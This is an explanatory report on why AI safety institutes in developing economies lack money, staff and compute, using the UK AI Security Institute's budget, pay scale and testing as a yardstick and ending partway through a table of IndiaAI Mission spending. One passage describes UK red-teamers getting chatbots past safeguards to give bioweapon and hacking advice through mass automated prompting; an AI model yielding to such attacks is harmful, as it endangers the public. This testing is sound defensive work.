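# Why AI safety institutes in developing economies are short of money, staff and computing, and what has been proposed

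## What a national AI safety body does and what it needs

An AI safety institute is a public body, or an office with a public mandate, that tests AI systems, researches their risks and advises its government. Names vary. The United Kingdom has an AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union does similar work through its AI Office. About a dozen governments have set up or announced such a body since 2023, most of them in rich countries. Developing economies, meaning those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, have smaller budgets, lower public pay, little computing hardware of their own and few people who can test AI models.

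*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the three earliest institutes, those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI in particular, and none had regulatory powers. Not all later bodies fit this pattern. The EU's AI Office, for example, can enforce the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Host organisations also differ. The American institute is part of a standards agency, while Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which was presumably cheaper than founding a new body.

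Araujo and his co-authors sort an institute's work into three functions. Research is mostly empirical and centres on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it fails. Standards work turns the findings into guidelines and protocols for companies and agencies. Cooperation means working with industry, other governments and the scientists who try to agree on what the evidence shows. Standards work and cooperation both draw on evaluations, since an institute that has never run one has little of its own to contribute to a standard or a meeting abroad.

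Araujo and colleagues collect objections from critics of the early institutes, who say that the institutes overlap with existing standards bodies, are so close to industry that they could lose their impartiality, and focus too narrowly, neglecting fairness, bias and national competitiveness. The last objection is a serious one in countries where the pressing questions about AI concern clinics, schools and farms. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues guessed that a second wave of institutes, with mandates covering innovation and benefits as well as safety, might suit developing countries better.

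### How the model spread

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the first AI safety institute that November, around the time of the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, dates the ones that followed: Japan in February 2024, the EU and Singapore in May, Canada and South Korea in November, India and France in January 2025, and Australia (announced) in November 2025. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, which Sengupta reads as a turn towards narrower security priorities and away from wider effects on society.

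On 21 November 2024 ten of these bodies met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's mission statement (2024) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten were still members when the network met in Seoul in 2026.

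Kenya is the only developing economy among them. India and Brazil have no seat, though India has an institute. Philip Thigo, Kenya's envoy, raised the point at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, at the launch of a separate research network for the Global South. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, he called the new network "timely but also late".

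### One evaluation, from risk to published result

Suppose an institute in East Africa wants to know whether a popular chatbot will help a criminal pose as a mobile-money agent in Kiswahili. (The case is invented, but fraud and impersonation are among the subjects on which Kenya's institute has written test tasks.)

Staff first have to decide what an evaluation is for. Members of the international network agree that evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they build anything, the first point listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In a paper on working with limited resources, France's institute recommends that evaluators decide, before that, whose decision the result will inform and which results would change it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the paper.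 This stage takes little besides specialists' time, but it needs both someone who knows how mobile-money fraud works in the country and someone who knows how language models fail.

The testers next need test data, the set of requests they will put to the chatbot. They can translate an existing benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) or write new tasks. Translation takes less effort but produces less relevant tasks. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) warn that Uhura, a benchmark that the African research community Masakhane translated from English, may import Western assumptions about what is worth testing. For example, an American bank-fraud script would leave out the mobile-money agent even if it were translated into flawless Kiswahili. Either way, native speakers have to write or check the tasks for each language.

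The institute also needs access to the models it tests. Testers who use an ordinary online service see only a model's inputs and outputs. That may be enough for the fraud question, but many rigorous audits require access to the model's internals, and testers need access before release if their results are to influence it. The developer decides whether to grant either kind of access. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined documents access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one, so their evidence arrived after the companies had made their release decisions. The institute doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but it must find hardware to run it on.

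Running the test takes compute, meaning processing hardware or rented time on it. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour. The number of hours needed varies enormously between tests. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 GPU-hours for a study of speech recognition, and a Barcelona-led evaluation of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Tests of AI agents, which work through long chains of actions with software tools, need more compute because every item involves many calls to the model. Testers also rarely run a test only once. To find out the worst the chatbot can do, they must try different prompts and settings until it performs at its best, a process called elicitation, and each attempt adds to the cost.

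That bill also depends on language, because commercial providers generally charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and their systems tend to split text in less common languages into more tokens than English text. Adan and colleagues cite research by Solatorio and others which found that speakers of these languages pay more per unit of useful output. Providers price in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency during a budget year raises the cost further.

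A second AI model can score thousands of answers quickly, but the network's joint tests found automated grading least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. For this evaluation, Kiswahili speakers would therefore need to read a good share of the transcripts. Network members recommend such checks even when resources are short, and they want the result to include an estimate of uncertainty.

The last stage is publication. The institute should describe its method fully enough for others to repeat it and state the main finding in words a minister can follow. It may withhold some details. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as the prompts that broke through a model's safeguards. In the fraud case, that would mean publishing how often the chatbot helped but keeping the most effective wording private. A few months later, the developer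 releases a new version, and the institute has to decide whether it has the resources to start again.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

An institute needs a test platform (the software and hardware, or standing contracts, for running, logging and scoring tests) and a core team that knows how to use it. These cost about the same however many tests it runs. The costs of writing tasks, paying annotators and buying model calls or GPU-hours rise with every test and every language.

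Fixed costs leave small institutes with disproportionately little money for testing. The number of tests an institute can run is its budget minus its fixed costs, divided by the cost of one test. In an invented example, a platform and a team cost $2 million a year, and each test in one language costs $50,000. An institute with $10 million a year can run 160 tests, at an average total cost of $62,500 each. An institute with a quarter of that budget, $2.5 million, can run only ten, a sixteenth as many, at an average of $250,000 each. An institute with $2 million can pay for its platform and team but can't run any tests.

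Testing in several languages adds to the cost. At the February summit, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, noted that India has 22 official languages. At the hypothetical price, running a single test in all 22 would cost $1.1 million, more than twice what the smaller institute has left after its fixed costs.

In practice, fixed costs are a little more flexible than this. A government can start with three people instead of fifteen, rent hardware by the hour and use what others publish for free. The network's first guidance document is public, and so are the draft practices for automated benchmark tests that the American institute released for comment. NIST (2026), the institute's parent agency, describes those drafts as part of its contribution to the network. The French advice to begin with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something helps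 with variable costs. But a very small team is fragile, because when one of three engineers leaves, the institute may lose much of its knowledge of its own platform.

Outside funding is often poorly suited to this problem because a project grant pays for a particular test and ends with it. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, from 2022 to 2025, ran on time-limited resources, and none documented having all three of dedicated compute, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but the public record shows no dedicated compute. The sample is not a census, since it covers only projects with public documentation. Still, the pattern makes sense, because project grants cover variable costs and leave fixed costs to a treasury that may not have the money.

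### Four asymmetries

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a November 2025 study by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, looks at AI safety institutes from the perspective of countries that are only now building them. The study, supported by the German political foundation Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, maps the governance structure, objectives and functions of existing and planned institutes in eleven jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, India, Brazil, Kenya and China. The researchers chose these jurisdictions to represent every region and include its major jurisdictions, according to the foundation's *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*.

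The Delhi researchers doubt that newcomers can copy the existing institutes wholesale. They write that countries in the Global South may have limited access to resources, or trouble allocating them, because of "economic and structural asymmetries". These countries are also poorly represented in international safety work, which affects how an institute functions and which partners it finds. The researchers recommend governance structures that include groups from outside government, more seats for the Global South in safety processes, and strategic use of whatever technical and financial resources a country has. These recommendations are sensible but rather general, and the researchers don't specify which resource a country should buy first. In May 2026 the centre and the Global Network Initiative, a body that works on technology and human rights, made a more direct request for money in a submission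 to a UN consultation. They asked for dedicated funds for AI capacity-building in what they call the Global Majority (CCG and GNI, 2026).

"Economic and structural asymmetries" becomes easier to work with once it is broken down into budgets, compute, salaries and expertise.

Money is the most obvious need, though budgets vary widely even among rich countries. According to figures that Araujo and colleagues gathered in 2024, which are now out of date, Canada had committed C$50 million and the EU €46.5 million for setup, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and around a dozen staff. The American institute still published a strategy and a plan for international work on standards. This suggests that an institute can do useful work on a modest budget, at least if it is part of a large standards agency.

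Compute is distributed far more unevenly. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. The figure covers AI practitioners in general and is weak evidence about government testers, but an institute recruits from that pool and often borrows time on the same university machines. They also cite Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, who divide the world into a "Compute North" and a "Compute South" and argue that countries without AI hardware within their borders are at a disadvantage in regulating and evaluating AI as well as in building it.

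Civil-service pay follows national wage levels, but a good evaluation engineer can apply to companies and institutes abroad. Low local wages reduce the cost of some work, since annotators and translators cost less in Nairobi than in London. But they also make it harder for an institute to hire the few people who could run its platform, and those people's salaries are part of its fixed costs.

Developing economies have people the rich institutes lack, who speak the local languages and know how local harms come about, but they are short of people who design evaluations and analyse the results. The Barcelona ultrasound study is an example. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria contributed the scans, and ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions received credit as co-authors for collecting images, but no African institution designed the evaluation or analysed the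 results. A shortage of hardware cannot explain this, because the study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card.

The severity of each shortage depends on the country. India and a Pacific island state are both developing economies, but they have very different prospects of running an institute. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) attribute such differences to what they call a "quadruple asymmetry" in the global governance of AI, which includes concentrated infrastructure.

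Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control that a list of shortages leaves out. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested and how results are scored. Infrastructure authority is control of the compute, data, funding and model access that a test depends on. An institute can borrow plenty of resources and still have neither kind of authority, and borrowing more on the same terms would not change that. In their twelve cases, African teams that held only design authority never got beyond partial independence. The two that reached a high level of independence, Sunbird and a South African team working on sentiment analysis, held both kinds. Adan and colleagues caution that the number of cases is small and that their definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat a test.

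## The United Kingdom's institute as a yardstick for budget, pay and computing

The UK's AI Security Institute comes closer than most to holding both design and infrastructure authority. It chooses its own tests and has the staff, money and hardware to run them, although it can see unreleased models only if their developers agree. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. A developing economy doesn't need to match all of this, but the figures give some idea of what the complete job costs and which parts a smaller institute would find hardest to buy.

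### What the British figures cover

Published totals for the institute's funding run from £66 million to £360 million, largely because they cover different periods.

The £66 million is an annual budget. In an October 2025 press release, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allocated it £240 million for the Spending Review period, which ends in 2029/30. DSIT's research budget for that period covers four financial years from 2026/27, so the allocation comes to about £60 million a year. The release covers only research and development money, which may explain the gap between £60 million and £66 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, mentions both the £240 million and the annual budget of about £66 million. The annual budget presumably comes mostly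 out of the larger sum, so adding the two figures would count most of the annual budget twice.

Some older accounts give a much lower figure. The summary table in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the European think tank CFG, lists £100 million, "funding secured until 2030". Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* gives the same number as funding "through 2030". Spread from late 2023 to 2030, that would be roughly £14 million a year. But further down, the CFG brief describes an initial investment of over £100 million plus a commitment to maintain the 2024/25 level of funding every year until 2030. The table omits this commitment, so a finance ministry that used the table's figure as a benchmark would underestimate British spending by more than three-quarters.

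The £360 million comes from a New York Times report of May 2026, which The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The article describes it as the government money behind the institute but gives no years, so it is probably a running total. It happens to equal the £240 million plus the further £120 million that the government promised in October 2026, five months after the article appeared.

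HM Treasury announced the new money in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor included it in his Budget. The Treasury did not say how many years the money will cover. If the government spread it over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it would add £40 million a year and bring the annual total to about £100 million. Computer Weekly reports that a minister has told Parliament the institute will be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This move may make later budgets hard to compare with the present ones.

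Headcounts vary too. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total, whereas the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it also has policy, operations and strategy teams. DSIT (2026) also reports over 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026.

### Computing that other budgets pay for

The computing comes on top of the £66 million. The £1.5 billion refers to the government's AI Research Resource and its exascale supercomputing programme. Other researchers also use these public facilities, but the institute gets priority. The government launched one of the machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, in July 2025. In its spending plan for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) funds the expansion of the AI Research Resource through its Digital Economy Unit, whose capital budget rises by £150.3 million, mainly for the expansion and for investments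 in British AI companies.

The £1.5 billion is the value of whole facilities, so we can't use it to work out how many GPU-hours the institute uses. But because the institute has access to those facilities, its own budget understates its resources. An institute in a country without a national AI supercomputer would have to rent hardware out of its own funds, so with a tenth of £66 million it would have much less than a tenth of the British institute's capacity.

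Some of the British spending helps other countries directly. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Small institutes that adopt it save part of the fixed cost of a test platform, but they still need engineers to maintain the software and adapt it to new tests.

### Budgets of the other early institutes

Fewer figures are available for the other rich-country bodies, and most date from 2024. The dollar values in the table use October 2026 exchange rates. That month, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as US$161 million, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave it as S$205.2 million. Only the British figures come directly from government sources.

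| Body | Reported funding | Period | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million (US$89 million) | Each financial year | £66 million | AI Security Institute |
| United Kingdom, 2026 Budget addition | £120 million (US$161 million) | Not stated | Unknown | HM Treasury |
| United States | About US$10 million | 2026 | About US$10 million | The Indian Express |
| Canada | C$50 million | 2024–2029 | C$10 million | CFG |
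| Singapore | S$50 million (US$39 million) | Set-up grant made in 2022 | Unknown | CFG |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | – | – | CFG |
| South Korea | No substantial detail announced in 2024 | – | – | CFG |

Digital Watch gives the Singaporean figure as "$50 million" without naming the currency, so an international reader will probably take it for American dollars. The grant predates the centre's role as a safety institute, and CFG could not tell how much of the money was left by 2024.

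The British institute has about nine times the annual budget of its American counterpart, whose budget has not changed since 2024/25. The British institute can also plan further ahead because its allocation runs to the end of the decade, while Congress, as CFG points out, sets the American institute's budget one year at a time. An institute funded this way will find it hard to promise engineers three years of work.

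An institute can do more with a small budget if it can draw on people whom someone else pays. The American institute, for example, has worked with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks, so it did not have to hire its own nuclear specialists. In Japan, according to Digital Watch, many members of the institute, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. That might suit a poorer country that has AI companies but can't match their salaries. It would also add to the worry that testers are too close to the firms they test, which critics have raised about the earliest institutes.

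A larger budget also doesn't guarantee quick hiring. CFG compared how fast the early institutes filled their senior research posts. The American institute, with $10 million, hired the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days. The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million and still had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist after more than 104 days. CFG used the delay to argue for a separate European institute, but the comparison still suggests that hiring rules can hold back an institute that has enough money.

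### What the money buys in an evaluation

In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models' performance on cyber tasks with that of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

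Besides a set of cyber tasks, such a comparison needs suitable hardware to run the open-weight models and access to the closed ones. The testers can tell that the gap is narrowing only because they kept measuring it through 2025. A team with funding for a single project could produce the first measurement but not the trend.

The finding is also useful to institutes that developers don't invite to test unreleased models. If the gap stays at four to seven months, these institutes can use open-weight models to study roughly the cyber abilities that the best closed models had half a year earlier. Open-weight models may also be the more important ones to test for an institute mainly concerned with what criminals in its own country can download and use without supervision.

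Testing safeguards uses resources differently. For the New York Times report, a journalist watched four of the institute's specialists try to make a chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon. It refused when they asked directly, but eventually complied after they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. In another test, the team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. The institute passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

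Six hours of a small team's time costs little, even in London. It costs more to employ people who can write the algorithm and recognise a dangerous answer, and to keep them on staff between tests. The companies also have to take the results seriously.

Pre-release access is even harder to price. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). DSIT reports access agreements with the major frontier developers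 and says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

Money alone cannot buy this access. Some AI companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, but if it is right, a new institute would need a record of good testing before companies gave it early access, and would find that record harder to build without such access. Britain's diplomatic influence and closeness to the United States probably helped too, and a larger budget would not give Kenya or Brazil those advantages.

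### Pay and the market for specialists

The institute could not have hired its staff on ordinary civil-service pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for research scientists and engineers, lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year (about $87,000 to $195,000). The salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance", which staff receive as ordinary pay.

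| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance is 39% to 50% of the total. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the whole increase at level 7 comes from the allowance. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, which adds about £11,500 at level 3 and £21,600 at the top level. The posts are outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data jobs.

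Other public research bodies in Britain pay less. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute (2026), the country's national institute for AI and data science, advertised research associate posts at £45,505 to £51,465 and senior ones at £57,000 to £58,482. The lowest salary on the safety institute's scale is higher than the top salary for those senior posts. This comparison rests on a few advertisements, and the jobs may not be equivalent. Even so, Britain, a rich country with a large AI research community, seems to have needed an exception to its pay rules to staff its safety institute.

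A poorer government would need a far larger exception. If an experienced government engineer earned the equivalent of $15,000 a year, for example, the government would have to add about $72,000, nearly five times the base salary, to match the bottom of the British scale. The British allowance is never much larger than the base salary. The government would also have to explain to judges, doctors and senior officials why a young engineer earns several times what they do. It could instead pay a university team to do the work, as India does, but universities compete for the same people.

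The British institute is one of those competitors. According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas. Other posts have stricter nationality rules but are open to Commonwealth citizens, including policy specialists from India and Kenya. Not every role needs security vetting, but the requirement keeps some foreign applicants out. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the United Kingdom, and the highest usually requires at least ten.

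Specialists from developing economies could move to London because the institute recruits openly, though this isn't evidence of how many do. With little more than 100 technical staff, the institute is too small to exhaust another country's supply of specialists on its own, and at one point in 2026 its careers page listed no open technical roles. AI companies employ far more people and generally pay more. The institute has hired many of their former staff, including its chief technology officer, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team. It competes partly on the appeal of the work. The head of the red team that the New York Times met was a 25-year-old American who had turned down the technology industry in San Francisco to join the institute. An institute in Nairobi or Brasília could similarly appeal to people who want to serve their own country, and some of them might then accept a modest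 salary. But a plan that depends on finding several such people is fragile. Even the British institute loses senior staff, and its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as its former chief scientist and former research director.

### Why the same work isn't proportionately cheaper

In a country where wages are a quarter of British wages, an institute would cost a quarter as much as the British one only if it spent its whole budget on local labour and local goods. A few specialists may cost nearly as much as in London if they have offers from abroad, and the dollar prices of compute and model use don't fall with local wages.

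The number of tests needed doesn't shrink with national income either. Developers decide how often to release new models, and people in Kampala and London may start using a new chatbot in the same week. A small institute can test fewer models than the British one, but then it knows less about the models people in its country are using.

An invented budget shows how these costs combine. Suppose an institute has $2 million a year. At British pay that would cover about twelve mid-level specialists with their pensions and leave nothing for anything else. The institute therefore hires 20 people at local wages, at a cost of $30,000 each, and only four specialists at $100,000 each, with pay fixed in dollars so that they don't leave. (The earlier example put the fixed costs of a platform and team at $2 million. This one assumes a leaner team that uses free software, so that some money remains for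 testing.)

| Item | Costs in local currency | Costs in dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rented compute | – | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Use of commercial models | – | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Overheads | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total** | **$800,000** | **$1,200,000** | **$2,000,000** |

The specialists are a sixth of the staff and receive 40% of the payroll. The overheads paid in dollars are mainly software licences and travel to international meetings.

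If everything in the local column cost four times as much in Britain and everything in the dollar column cost the same, the British version of this institute would cost 4 × $0.8 million + $1.2 million, or $4.4 million. Local prices would be 75% lower than in Britain, but the institute as a whole would be only about 55% cheaper. The percentage saving shrinks as the institute does more testing, because most of the extra money goes on compute and model use.

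The budget is also exposed to the exchange rate. Suppose a dollar costs 100 units of local currency when parliament votes the budget, so the institute receives 200 million units, 80 million for local costs and 120 million for dollar costs. During the year the currency loses 20% of its dollar value. One unit now buys 0.8 cents instead of one cent, so a dollar costs 125 units, 25% more than before, and the institute's dollar costs rise to 150 million units. If local prices don't rise as well, the institute needs 230 million units in total, 15% more than it received.

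In general, if a share *s* of the costs is in dollars and the currency loses a fraction *d* of its dollar value, the cost in local currency rises by

*s* × (1/(1 − *d*) − 1).

With *s* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, costs rise by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, or 15%. The increase grows more than proportionally with the depreciation. If the currency lost 40% of its value, the same institute's costs would rise by 40%, since 0.6 × (1/0.6 − 1) = 0.4.

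A 15% increase is difficult to absorb because most of the institute's costs are hard to cut within a year. If the treasury won't provide the missing 30 million units, the institute will probably have to take them from compute and model use, on which it had planned to spend $700,000. The shortfall is $240,000 at the new exchange rate, so the institute would have to cut that spending by about a third. It would also lose roughly a third of its testing, even though it kept all its staff and received the full budget that parliament had voted.

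Governments can limit this risk with forward contracts, which fix in advance the price of currency that a buyer will need later. DSIT uses them for its payments to EU programmes, and its accounts for 2026–27 include a £178 million provision for possible exchange-rate movements on these contracts. A developing country's treasury could buy dollars forward for its institute, ideally together with those it needs for fuel or medicines. That would make the cost predictable but not low, because when investors expect a currency to weaken, its forward price usually includes much of the expected fall.

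Another option is for a government to buy graphics processors, paying for them once at that day's exchange rate and afterwards mostly for electricity and maintenance. But buying requires a large sum upfront, and the processors go out of date, so renting makes more sense for an institute that runs only a few large tests a year. Company credits can also replace some of the dollar spending for a while. Even the British government accepts them. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million worth to its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the safety institute.

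The institute could also pay its specialists in local currency. In the example, this would reduce the share of dollar costs from 60% to 40%, so the same depreciation would raise total costs by 10% instead of 15%. The four specialists would bear the difference, as each salary would fall during the year from $100,000 to $80,000 in dollar terms, below the lowest salary on the British scale.

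## India: a small safety budget spread across universities

India is a lower-middle-income country, but its government has approved an AI programme worth more than a billion dollars and arranged subsidised access to over 45,000 graphics processors. National poverty therefore can't fully explain any shortage of money at its safety institute. The government announced the institute in January 2025, and in October 2026 a senior official still described its formal constitution as a future step.

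### Twenty months of setting up

The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. It comes under Safe and Trusted AI, one of the mission's seven pillars. IndiaAI, a division of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, runs the mission for the IT ministry.

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the planned institute would advise or regulate, and how the government would choose its members. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), mentioned a consultation with industry, academics, civil society and international bodies but answered neither question. About six weeks later the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the mission would "incubate" the institute,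 and universities, research bodies and companies would join as partners.

Official statements since then conflict on whether the institute exists. When IndiaAI invited partners in May 2025, it described the institute as established. On 29 July 2026 the government said the institute "was being established", according to the lawyer Prashant Mali in Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*. Mali adds that the institute has no regulatory powers, so it could not license a model or order a developer to shut one down.

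The job advertisements support the later description. IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) advertises a single contract post in New Delhi, with applications due by 2 June 2026. The director's duties include settling the institute's scope of work and recruiting its researchers, engineers and policy specialists. IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026), from September, advertises another contract post, for someone to run the whole safety pillar and help with the institute's "institutional design". The institute is probably not testing many models, since it is still hiring people to decide its scope and design.

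The number of permanent staff at the institute is not public. The general manager is to lead a team and outside consultants, so the pillar has some people, but it's unclear from the advertisement how many there are or whether any of them work for the institute. In a 1 October Hindustan Times article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, a think-tank initiative, wrote as though the search for a director was still going on.

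The government has other sources of advice on AI. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* describes a committee of experts that briefs AIGEG, a group of ministers' deputies, departmental secretaries and senior advisers. The committee includes two professors from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) and representatives of industry associations. Its members are to assess new AI capabilities and identify risks, but they have other jobs, and someone else would have to run the tests.

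### Cells and projects

In a hub-and-spoke institute, a small central office commissions work from universities and other partners. Each Indian partner is to set up a "cell", which together form what IndiaAI calls the institute's decentralised capacity. The hub divides work among the cells according to their expertise and the support they offered in their applications, and it can reassign them as needs change. The money comes as grant-in-aid, a government grant with conditions attached. Universities, research institutes, public agencies, companies and startups could apply if they had AI expertise and the necessary infrastructure. IndiaAI extended the application deadline by a month, to 9 July 2025.

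The research that the pillar has funded came through separate calls for projects, and the first eight awards predate the institute. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) lists them. Judging by their titles, three would give an institute something to test with:

- Track-LLM, a framework for testing large language models, from the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham;
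- ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit from Civic Data Labs for auditing algorithms with public participation;
- tools for assessing the fairness of AI models, from IIIT Delhi, a technical university.

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, is a partner in the first and third of these projects. The other five projects are mainly about building better systems. IIT Jodhpur works on machine unlearning, or removing something a trained model has learned, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur works on bias in health care. IIT Roorkee is developing synthetic data to reduce bias, and two other groups work on privacy and on explaining a model's decisions.

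By July 2026 the number of projects had risen to 13. Business Standard's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission* lists their fields, which now include deepfake detection, AI forensics and the security of generative AI. Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation site that summarised a government release, names three projects outside the first eight. All three detect forged video or audio, and one, at IIT Kharagpur, aims to catch cloned voices in real time. That could be very useful against fraud, but deepfake detectors examine recordings and cannot show what a new chatbot will help a criminal do.

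Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". He may be using a strict definition, and Chaudhuri says that work on Indian benchmarks has begun. But Vatsa is close to the work he criticises, since his institution holds one of the pillar's grants.

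### What ₹20.46 crore buys

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology also gave Parliament the mission's budget by pillar. Indian budgets use crore, a unit of ten million. The dollar figures use a rate of ₹90 to the dollar.

| Part of the mission | Five-year allocation (₹ crore) | US$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 507 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (Indian AI models) | 1,971.37 | 219 | 19.0% |
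| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 216 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 98 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 77 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 22 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 11 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 2.3 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **10,371.92** | **1,152** | **100%** |

Compute gets 223 times as much money as safety, and even the reserve for overheads and contingencies is five times the safety allocation. The safety allocation is worth between $2.2 million and $2.4 million at any exchange rate from ₹85 to ₹95 to the dollar.

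That money has to cover the whole pillar, including the research grants, guidelines and self-assessment checklists as well as the institute. The government drew up the mission's budget before it announced the institute, and no separate budget for the institute is public. If the 13 projects used all of the money, each would receive about ₹1.6 crore ($175,000), and nothing would be left for the institute.

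The pillar has an average of about ₹4.1 crore ($455,000) a year over five years. In London, that would pay just over two specialists at the top of the British institute's pay scale. It would buy more in India, but it is less than a quarter of the $2 million that the hypothetical lean institute in the previous section needed.

The government doesn't seem to have revised the allocation since. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) gave the same figure in March, and Financial Express (2026) repeated it later that year under the misleading heading "total expenditure", although these are the original five-year allocations. Public accounts don't break down the mission's actual spending by pillar.

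### Money the mission did not spend

The mission as a whole has spent far less than planned. The yearly figures come from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), and a PRS Legislative Research analysis gives the same totals, rounded.

| Financial year | Original budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
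| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000.00 | – | – |

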